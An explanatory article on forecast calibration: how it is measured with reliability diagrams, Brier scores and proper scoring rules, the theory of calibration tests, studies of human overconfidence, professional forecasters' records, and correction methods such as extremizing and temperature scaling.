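# Calibration: matching stated probabilities to how often things happen

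## How calibration is measured, and what it leaves out

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seventy of them, and she is calibrated overall if the same holds for every other probability she uses. Calibration can only be judged from a record of many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is consistent with both rain and no rain.

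The idea comes from meteorology, where forecasters give a probability of rain every day and soon learn whether it rained. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the standard score for such forecasts in 1950, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to calculate the part of that score due to calibration.

### Drawing the curve

The usual picture is a calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram. Take a set of forecasts with known outcomes and sort them into groups by stated probability, so that all the 20% forecasts sit together, all the 30% forecasts sit together, and so on. Work out for each group what share of the events happened, and plot that share against the stated probability. For a calibrated forecaster the points fall on the diagonal, or near it. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*,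 uses a small example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The middle of this curve is close to the diagonal, but the ends are not. A quarter of the "impossible" events happened, and one of the eight "certain" ones did not. Both errors show overconfidence, which makes the curve flatter than the diagonal when it extends along the whole range, too high on the left and too low on the right. Underconfidence makes the curve steeper, so that events given a 70% chance happen 90% of the time and events given a 30% chance happen 10% of the time. A curve can also lie entirely below the diagonal. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports that pattern in two sets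 of solar-flare forecasts, one from Belgium's Royal Observatory and one from Trinity College Dublin. Both sets overpredicted flares, which is different from overconfidence, because a forecaster who says 30% when 10% would be right is, if anything, underconfident.

It would be rash to say much about the forecaster in the table, though, because only eight forecasts stand behind each end of the curve. Even with perfect calibration and independent events, the share in a group of n forecasts at probability p scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For ten forecasts at 70% that is 14 percentage points. In such a group the share comes out at 50% or lower, or at 90% or higher, about three times in ten, with nothing wrong at all. Getting the standard deviation down to five points takes 84 forecasts at 70%. (Forecasts of 0% and 100% are the exception, since one rainy day after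 a 0% forecast is enough to refute it.)

Many forecasters, and most computer models, rarely state the same probability twice, so whoever draws the curve has to group nearby values. The choice of groups can change the curve considerably. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows this with one method's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 92 days in 2016. Curves drawn with nine, ten and eleven groups of equal width looked drastically different. The paper instead uses an algorithm to choose the groups, merging neighbors until the observed share never falls as the stated probability rises. It also adds a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance in a sample of that size. Numbers that summarize the curve also depend on the grouping, including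 machine learning's expected calibration error, which is an average of the gaps between the curve and the diagonal.

### The Brier score and its parts

It is awkward to rank people by a curve. The Brier score boils a record down to one number, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for both outcomes and comes out twice as large, which is worth checking before comparing scores from different studies.)

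Murphy's contribution, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), was to split the score into parts. Suppose there are N forecasts in all. Group k holds n_k forecasts, all at probability p_k, and a share s_k of its events happened. Write b for the base rate, the share of all N events that happened. Then

Brier score = miscalibration term − resolution + uncertainty

where

- miscalibration term = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − s_k)²
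- resolution = (1/N) Σ n_k (s_k − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The miscalibration term is the average squared distance between the curve and the diagonal. Murphy called it "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. Resolution measures how well the forecaster sorts events into groups that happen more or less often than the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it.

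The formula follows from splitting up variances. Within a group, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome equals (p_k − s_k)² plus s_k(1 − s_k), the variance of the outcomes. Averaged over all the groups, this variance equals b(1 − b) minus the resolution. In Kolassa's example, the miscalibration term contributes only 0.012 to the Brier score of 0.199, even though the ends of the curve look bad.

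In an invented example, it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of them. B says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of them. Forecaster C sorts the days into the same two groups but says 100% for the first and 5% for the second.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
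|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

B's resolution is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.09. C's is the same, because resolution depends on how the days are sorted into groups, not on the probabilities stated for each group. C is ten percentage points off in both groups, which adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. A is perfectly calibrated just from looking up how often it rains, but still scores much worse than C.

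C's fault is also the easier one to repair. A listener who has seen C's record can read "100%" as 90% and "5%" as 15%, and has thereby turned C into B. Nobody can do the same for A, whose forecasts carry no information about which days are different. Zhu and Ebert, who work on forecast verification at the US and Australian weather services, make the point in general terms: statistical correction can always fix calibration after the fact, and it can't add resolution. (In practice the correction needs a long enough record, and a forecaster whose habits stay put.)

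Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 and 1, regardless of the outcomes. Measured as the variance of the stated probabilities, it is 0 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.144 for C. C is sharper than B but no better at telling wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who picks 30 of the 100 days at random, and says 100% for those and 0% for the rest, makes every forecast as sharp as it can be. If nine of her 30 days are wet, as chance would suggest, her resolution is zero and her Brier score is 0.42, twice as bad as A's. Sharpness is desirable only in a calibrated forecaster, for whom p_k equals s_k in every group and sharpness, measured this way, equals resolution.

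Brier scores from different sets of events aren't comparable. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, always saying 2% takes no skill but scores 0.0196, far better than B. Small samples also inflate resolution. In the extreme case, no two forecasts state the same probability, so every group contains one event, every share is 0 or 1, and resolution reaches its maximum even for someone who guesses. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes the general bias, in which the split computed from a sample makes the score that recalibration could achieve look better than it is.

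### Proper scoring rules

Could B get a better score by shading her numbers, say by rounding 90% up to 100%? Not by her own lights. Suppose she believes that the probability of rain is q and reports p. With probability q it rains and she scores (1 − p)², and otherwise she scores p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She cannot change the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so she expects to do best by reporting what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

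Not every scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A contest scored this way would lead many people to claim certainty they don't have.

The other common proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and one who says 99.9% and is wrong gets 0.998. The logarithmic penalties, using natural logarithms, are 4.6 and 6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% gets the maximum Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

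That changes the ranking of the three rain forecasters. B's average logarithmic score is 0.40 and A's is 0.61, but C now comes last with an infinite score, because C said 100% on two days that stayed dry. Rankings also reverse in real data. In the solar-flare forecasts studied by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587.

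The right scoring rule depends on how people use the forecasts. Many people act, by canceling a picnic or evacuating a town, once the probability passes some threshold. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses that such people suffer at different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts enormous weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits users who care whether a disaster has a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But it also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, however good their other forecasts were, and some statisticians find this unacceptable.

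The link to decisions also explains why calibration is worth having. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) considers a person who takes forecasts at face value and picks the best action for each. If the forecasts are scored by her losses, the miscalibration term is exactly her regret, which is how much she could have reduced her losses by switching, for each stated probability, to whichever single action would have worked best on the days with that forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, this regret goes to zero in the long run for every bounded loss at once. A's listeners have no regret of this kind, even though they carry an umbrella either every day or never.

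### What a coherent forecaster expects of herself

The discussion so far treats calibration as something an outsider checks. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid asked what a forecaster should expect such a check to show about her own forecasts. His forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, which means that her probabilities obey the laws of probability and that she updates them on everything she learns. Because they obey those laws, no set of bets at her odds can guarantee her a loss. Each day she forecasts tomorrow's rain, and the next day she sees whether it rained.

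A critic can choose which days to check by any rule that decides on each day before the critic sees its weather. The rule might be "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after a wet one". Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to passing this test, meaning that if the critic's list goes on forever, the gap between the share of wet days on it and her average forecast for those days will shrink to zero. This is because, according to her own beliefs, the difference between each day's outcome and her forecast has an average of zero given everything that came before, so the average of these differences over the list approaches zero as the list grows.

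Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Few forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and no realistic forecaster is certain of being so, yet coherence requires this certainty. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that she thinks is as likely to be exceeded as not, and 80% of days turn out warmer. To remain coherent, she has to attribute this to luck. If she instead looks at her record and starts lowering her 30% forecasts to 20%, she is incoherent, because she had already taken that record into account when she arrived at 30%. Dawid argued that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a computer model's and revise them when the record is bad, even if doing so is incoherent.

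Joseph Kadane, a statistician who replied to Dawid in the same journal issue, accepted the theorem but was not troubled by the paradox. To have the beliefs that the theorem assumes, a person must decide in advance how she would respond to every observation she might make, including the discovery of new meteorological theories, and no one can do that. If Kadane is right, a bad record mostly shows that she had not worked out some of these responses, and correcting for it is common sense. He also stressed that coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, even though she will be wrong within a week.

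The theorem depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers a forecaster who has to give all her probabilities before seeing any outcome, as people do in a quiz. If she regards a set of events as interchangeable, she expects to be calibrated on them if and only if she also regards them as independent. For example, a forecaster might think the polls are equally likely to be right, in which case a party will win about 90% of fifty similar districts, or off, in which case it will win about 30%. She can reasonably give the party a 60% chance in each district, even though she is nearly certain that its share of wins will be far from 60%. A bad calibration curve on questions with a common cause may therefore be weak evidence about the person who answered them. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that earlier experiments had not tested for independence,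 though they guessed that the overconfidence those experiments found was real.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid's theorem is about what a forecaster believes. Whether she is in fact calibrated depends on the weather. An opponent who hears each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The gap between stated probability and observed share would then be at least 50 points in every group, and the miscalibration term would be at least 0.25. This works against any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, since the opponent can work out each forecast in advance. In a gentler version from Oakes (1985), the opponent only sets the chance of rain each day, always at some value other than the forecast.

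The forecaster can escape this trap by choosing her number partly at random. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that this lets her make her miscalibration as small as she likes against any sequence of weather. The result holds even if her opponent knows her method and all her past forecasts, as long as he can't see today's random draw.

One proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who decides whether it rains. She can only forecast 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and her loss is the miscalibration term. If the opponent had to announce his strategy first, she could compute the probability of rain it implied each day, round it to the nearest allowed value, and over a long enough run keep her expected loss to about 1/k or less. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves makes no difference when both sides can randomize, so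 she can guarantee the same expected loss without the announcement.

Later work produced rules simple enough to run by hand. In one, the forecaster finds two neighboring values, say 40% and 50%, such that it has rained too often after forecasts of 40% and too seldom after forecasts of 50%, then tosses a suitably weighted coin to choose between them. Rain improves the record at 50% and worsens the one at 40%, and a dry day does the opposite. Either way, the two effects nearly cancel on average. The rule uses only past forecasts and outcomes, with no information about clouds or air pressure.

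Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that a calibration test can't distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities. Stricter checks offer limited help. If the weather keeps alternating between two dry days and two wet days, a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, and it fails only when checked on the days that follow two dry ones. But randomized forecasts can pass even that check, along with any other list of such checks that a computer could carry out. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a broader result in 2003. If a test reaches a verdict in finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can pass it just as reliably.

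There are ways around Sandroni's result, but most are exotic. Lance Fortnow and Vohra built a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only with a fast method for factoring large numbers. Real forecasters don't toss a coin to choose between 40% and 50% anyway. In practice, the trick to look out for is A's, which is to quote the base rate every time.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to calibration on other grounds in 1985, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*. He argued that in the long run it can't be used to choose between two coherent forecasters who get feedback, because each is already sure of passing. He also argued that in the short run it is worse than useless as an incentive, because it isn't a proper score. B's case illustrates the short-run problem. Suppose B believes her own forecasts, regards the days as independent, and gets paid for a low miscalibration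 term over the 100 days. If she reports honestly, her expected miscalibration term is about 0.0022, all of it due to chance. If she hides what she knows and says 30% every day, it falls to 0.0012, because the total number of wet days is easier to predict than the number in each of her groups.

The Brier score is much harder to game than calibration, and Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by it and not by calibration alone. If rain is a fair coin toss each day, nobody can stay below 0.25 in the long run. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who has noticed the pattern scores 0, while one who always says 50% is just as well calibrated but scores 0.25. Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster who can already sort days by their chance of rain can easily become calibrated. The method replaces each forecast with the share of wet days among the earlier days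 that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's miscalibration term, even against a hostile opponent, and it requires no knowledge of weather.

A Brier score alone can't show how good a forecaster is, because it also depends on how predictable the events were. A score of 0.20 may be poor on easy questions but superb on hard ones. To judge it, we need another forecaster's score on the same questions, or at least the base rate for those questions.

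## How well people's confidence matches the facts

Unlike weather forecasters, most people never get a daily record of how their forecasts turned out, so psychologists have mostly measured their calibration with quizzes. Each question has two possible answers, as in "Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?" The person picks one and gives the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After fifty or a hundred questions, the experimenter compares the average stated probability with the share of right answers. If the average is higher, the person is classed as overconfident.

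In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early experiments and found overconfidence in most of them. Military personnel at the US Defense Intelligence School, staff of an Oregon research institute and British undergraduates all produced much the same calibration curve, well below the diagonal that represents perfect calibration. Knowing the subject did not by itself improve calibration. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general knowledge questions, and they got 76% right on both.

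The difficulty of the questions mattered much more. In 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but the average stated probability only ranged from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder quizzes, but not nearly enough, and they were underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. On very hard tasks, such as guessing whether European or Asian children had drawn a sketch or whether a stock would be up in three weeks, people were right about half the time however sure they felt.

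In an early exception, 150 Israeli students in 1972 gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. They had no training and no expertise in foreign affairs, yet over most of the range their probabilities were close to how often the outcomes happened. Lichtenstein and colleagues had no explanation for the result.

### Ranges that are too narrow

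When a question has a numerical answer, an experimenter can ask for a range. The person names a low value that they think has only a 1% chance of being too high, and a high value that they think has only a 1% chance of being too low. Over many questions, 2% of the true values should fall outside these ranges. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tried this on Harvard business students in 1969, 46% fell outside. Another group gave ranges that should have missed once in 500 questions but missed 40% of the time. Asking for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values hardly helped, as 38% of the true values still fell outside. In most of the other early studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected, ranges that should have missed 2% of true values missed 20% to 50%.

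Lack of information only partly explains why people's ranges miss so often. In a 1973 study by Thomas Brown, 31 people gave ranges for 14 quantities, including a future value of the consumer price index, with years of past figures in front of them. Their ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would have contained the true value.

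People's ranges contain too few true values partly because their widths are uneven. Suppose a person's errors follow a bell curve and she is trying to give 90% ranges. If half her ranges are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide, the average width is right, but only 79% of her ranges contain the true value, because the narrow ranges lose more true values than the wide ones gain. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that such variation contributes, but that the main cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. On the same bell curve, a 90% range shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the true value 49% of the time.

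How overconfident people appear depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) had people judge the probability that a given range contained the true value, and the overconfidence almost disappeared. People also don't seem to believe their own ranges. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which participants produced 90% ranges and then estimated that these would be right perhaps half the time.

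Winman and colleagues propose that people give ranges that are too narrow because they recall a few similar cases and treat the spread among them as the spread of the whole population, not because they wish to look certain. Someone estimating the size of an unfamiliar city might recall five comparable ones. The range from the smallest to the largest of five random cases covers, on average, only two-thirds of the population they come from, so even a person who uses the full range will usually cover well under 90% of it. Judging how likely a given range is to contain the answer is easier, because the share of remembered cases that fall inside it is a fair estimate of the true share.

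*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't. Overprecision is being too certain of your own answer, and the clearest case is giving a range that is too narrow.

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks while also believing that they did worse than others. In one study, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although the average chance has to be about 50%. Moore and Healy explain this by imperfect information. Suppose that everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 and a hard quiz leaves everyone with 1. A person has some sense of how badly she did, so she might guess 2 for herself. She knows less about how the others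 did, so she might guess 3 for them. She has overestimated her score and still thinks she is below average.

The two-choice quiz can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of each answer also expects too high a score. Critics have found other reasons to be careful with the quiz evidence.

### Trick questions and random error

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the way quiz questions are chosen. People often answer from clues that usually work, for instance that the warmer of two cities lies farther south. Quiz writers tend to pick exceptions, such as Rome, which is north of New York. If a clue works 80% of the time and a person says 80% whenever she uses it, she is calibrated in ordinary life but will look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions. Lichtenstein and colleagues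 had already noticed this problem, and gave the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. The remedy is to draw questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of large German cities. With such questions, the overconfidence more or less disappeared.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied that the city questions were easier. People got 72% of them right, compared with 53% on the general quiz, so the hard–easy effect could account for the difference. Juslin, Winman and Olsson tested this by pooling the results of two-choice quizzes in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000).

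| | Questions chosen by the experimenter (95 samples) | Questions drawn at random (35 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 73% | 73% |
| Share of right answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident whether an experimenter had picked the quiz questions or they were drawn at random, but they got more of the picked questions wrong. Juslin and colleagues then compared hard quizzes of both kinds on which people got 65% of the answers right, and found 10 points of overconfidence for picked questions and 5 for random ones. Griffin and Tversky's objection therefore explains at most part of the difference. But people were still overconfident on hard questions drawn at random.

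Random error can produce a gap like that. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, pointed out that a person with perfectly calibrated private judgments will look miscalibrated if she turns them into numbers a little erratically. Suppose she answers 1,200 questions. On 400 she guesses and gets half right, on 400 her private probability is 75% and she gets 300 right, and on 400 she knows the answer. She can write down 50%, 75% or 100%. A quarter of the time she writes a number one step too high, and a quarter of the time one step too low, but if the scale has no step in that direction, she writes her private probability.

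| Stated probability | Questions that received it | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 guesses, 100 at 75% | 225 of 400 | 56% |
| 75% | 100 guesses, 200 at 75%, 100 known | 300 of 400 | 75% |
| 100% | 100 at 75%, 300 known | 375 of 400 | 94% |

Her calibration curve is too flat, and her "certain" answers are wrong 6% of the time, although she was never privately certain of anything false. If we sort the same answers by what she really knew, she looks underconfident instead, because her stated confidence averaged 94% on the 400 questions she knew.

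Random errors in stated probabilities create a hard–easy effect, in which people seem overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones. For example, a person who makes such errors and guesses every answer on a quiz might state an average probability of 56% and get 50% right. If she knew every answer, she would state an average of 94% and get 100% right. Juslin and colleagues estimated the actual amount of random error from almost 40,000 quiz answers, and errors of that size would produce about the same gaps, six points at each end.

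Luck in the choice of questions adds to the hard–easy effect. Suppose four people are all 75% confident and would all get 75% right in the long run. By chance, two of them get 80% on a particular quiz and two get 70%. The first pair looks underconfident and the second overconfident, each by five points, so overconfidence seems to rise with difficulty even though all four are perfectly calibrated. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that perfectly calibrated people will show a hard–easy effect on almost any realistic set of quizzes. The effect is therefore very weak evidence about how people judge their own knowledge.

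In Juslin and colleagues' data, each 10-point drop in the percentage of right answers came with about 6 more points of overconfidence. After they corrected for both problems, the increase fell to 2 points, which could have been chance. They concluded that two-choice quizzes offer little or no support for a general mental bias towards overconfidence, though they warned that errors can build up when corrections are combined.

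This argument seems right about the bias, but it doesn't make the stated probabilities more reliable. Harvey (1997) objected that the critics who appeal to random error use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction hardly matters to a listener. If a person's "100%" comes true 94% of the time, the listener should read it as 94%, whether the cause is bias or random error. Random error of the estimated size also doesn't explain the worst results. On the quiz where people got 43% right, they were overconfident by at least 22 points, and most of that must come from something else, perhaps the choice of questions.

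*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) argues that even perfectly rational people will often look miscalibrated. Dorst, a philosopher, asked several dozen people three trivia questions, on which their confidence averaged 64% and their accuracy 44%. His paper poses the same questions and gives false answers in a footnote, so a reader who trusts him becomes certain and is wrong every time, without having been unreasonable. Dorst wants researchers to work out how far a rational person's confidence would differ from their accuracy on a given quiz before comparing real people with that standard. This is a fair demand for studies of whether people are irrational, but it matters less for deciding how much to trust the probabilities they state.

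Overprecision in ranges holds up against these criticisms better than any other finding in the quiz literature. The choice of questions affects it. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's questions were about the respondents' own tastes, which are hard to turn into trick questions, and on those the ranges missed 17% of the time, still far more than the expected 2%. Researchers disagree about the cause. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in ranges to random error interacting with the format, while Soll and Klayman attribute it mainly to systematic narrowness. Moore and Healy report that 90% ranges typically contain the truth less than half the time, and that changing the format makes the problem larger or smaller but doesn't reverse it.

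Overconfidence also varies by culture. A 1997 study by Yates, Lee and Bush found that a Chinese sample was more overconfident on general-knowledge questions than an American one (summarized in Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022, *Calibration and incentives*). Nobody has established whether such differences come from how people use the probability scale or from something deeper.

### Professional records

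Some people who make similar forecasts for years are better calibrated than students taking a quiz. The psychologist Gideon Keren tested this on bridge players in 1987. Bridge begins with an auction, in which the winning side makes a contract to take a certain number of tricks. After the auction, Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. Players have to think about this when they decide how high to bid, and they learn within minutes whether the contract succeeded.

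The experts were well calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs said 100% in over 29% of their judgments and were right in 78% of those. Experts said 100% in only 2.5% of their judgments and were right every time they did. The amateurs were certain and wrong in about 6% of all their judgments. Their 100% forecasts alone add about 0.014 to the miscalibration term of their Brier score, which is more than the whole term in Kolassa's example. Keren's explanation was that experts see many similar cases, get prompt feedback on each, and have long practice in judging them.

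Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the amateur half of the study at four tournaments in Warsaw, where 190 players made 2,318 predictions. About 40% of the contracts they thought nearly hopeless succeeded, but only about 75% of those they thought nearly certain did. Offering prizes for accuracy made no difference. It also made no difference whether the forecaster was trying to make the contract or defeat it, which is evidence against wishful thinking as the cause.

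Weather forecasters have the most impressive record. The US Weather Bureau compared its rain forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968 with the weather that followed. For the period just ahead, the stated probabilities differed from how often it rained by an average of 3 percentage points. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reached a similarly favorable conclusion about rain and temperature forecasts in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*.

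Calibration varies widely across other professions. In 1981, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked physicians for the probability that patients with a cough had pneumonia, then checked with X-rays. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in 2014. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has scored its staff's predictions about the grants they recommend.

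| Who | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US weather forecasters, 1967–68 | Rain, over 16,800 forecasts for each period ahead | Average gap of 3 points for the nearest period and 5 for the furthest |
| Expert bridge players (Keren) | Whether a contract would succeed | Well calibrated; always right when they said 100% |
| Amateur bridge players (Keren) | The same | Overconfident; right 78% of the time when they said 100% |
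| Amateur bridge players (Krawczyk and Wilamowski) | The same, 2,318 predictions | Overconfident at both ends of the scale |
| Physicians | Pneumonia in 1,531 patients | Far too high; roughly one in five had it when physicians were nearly sure |
| Tetlock's experts | Political and economic events, about 82,000 forecasts | Overconfident; about 15% of "impossible" events happened and about 25% of "certain" ones did not |
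| Canadian intelligence analysts | World events, 1,514 forecasts | Well calibrated, with some underconfidence |
| Open Philanthropy staff | Outcomes of grants, 743 predictions scored by 2022 | Roughly calibrated, but overconfident near the top of the scale |

Scoring calibration requires forecasters to state their confidence as numbers, because "likely" may mean 55% to one person and 90% to another. After the event, a forecaster can claim whichever meaning fits the outcome. In 1906 the Australian astronomer W. Ernest Cooke reported that 79% of the weather forecasts he had labeled "doubtful" came true. Since "doubtful" has no agreed value, it is impossible to tell whether he was underconfident.

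The physicians may have stated probabilities that were too high because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, rather than because they lacked knowledge. Some early rain forecasts were also too high, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected a similar motive, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

The Canadian analysts' results are harder to explain, because forecasts about world events rarely get the quick, clear feedback that bridge players and weather forecasters receive. The analysts still did much better than Tetlock's experts. They were also more underconfident on harder questions, the opposite of the hard–easy effect. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison can't show which had better judgment, but the analysts' results do show that overconfidence isn't inevitable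 in this kind of work.

Keren's explanation fits the weather forecasters well. Their calibration in 1967–68 was better than in most earlier studies, and Murphy credited their growing experience with probabilities. But playing bridge often and learning the results isn't always enough to make players well calibrated. The Warsaw amateurs also saw the outcome of every deal, though they had rarely put a number on their chances before. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. They knew how good they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident.

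Good calibration on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. In two experiments, American weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed the true value 25% of the time. The ranges missed it 27% and 21% of the time. In a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, participants with a background in weather forecasting spread probabilities over categories of temperature up to five days ahead and of total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the outcomes fell where the forecasts allowed only a 2% chance.

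## Correcting probabilities: training, pooling and machine recalibration

Bridge experts and weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested whether similar feedback would improve other people's calibration. In their first experiment, people gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff couldn't explain why the training worked as well as it did. The speed of the improvement suggests that people mostly learned how to use the scale, for instance that they should give about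 85% to answers they had been calling certain.

The best evidence on training for real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, so differences in who seeks out training don't distort the comparison. The course covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each year's tournament, a small gain but a remarkable one for a course that took less than an hour.

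Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training and working in teams each improved both calibration and resolution. They also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams of their own, which improved their calibration and resolution further. The second-year scores below are on Brier's original scale, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as they would be on the scale used so far.

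| Second-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters' scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year. They should have if the superforecasters had simply been lucky in the first. But the superforecasters also had better teammates in the second year, so the table can't show how much of their lead they would have kept working alone.

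Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells calibration training, reports that most of his trainees become well calibrated within a day.

### Stretching and shrinking the log-odds

It is also possible to leave the forecaster alone and correct her numbers. Replacing each stated probability with the share of events that happened at that probability takes a long record, because every value needs its own group of past forecasts. A rule with a single adjustable number needs much less data. The usual one works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The rule is

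new log-odds = a × old log-odds

which is the same as raising the odds to the power a. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. With a = 2 the odds become 49 to 9, or 84%, and a probability of 30% becomes 16%. This is extremizing, and it corrects underconfidence. To correct overconfidence, a has to be below 1. Machine learning researchers prefer to divide the log-odds by a "temperature" T, which is just 1/a, and they call the method temperature scaling. With T = 2, a forecast of 90% goes from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

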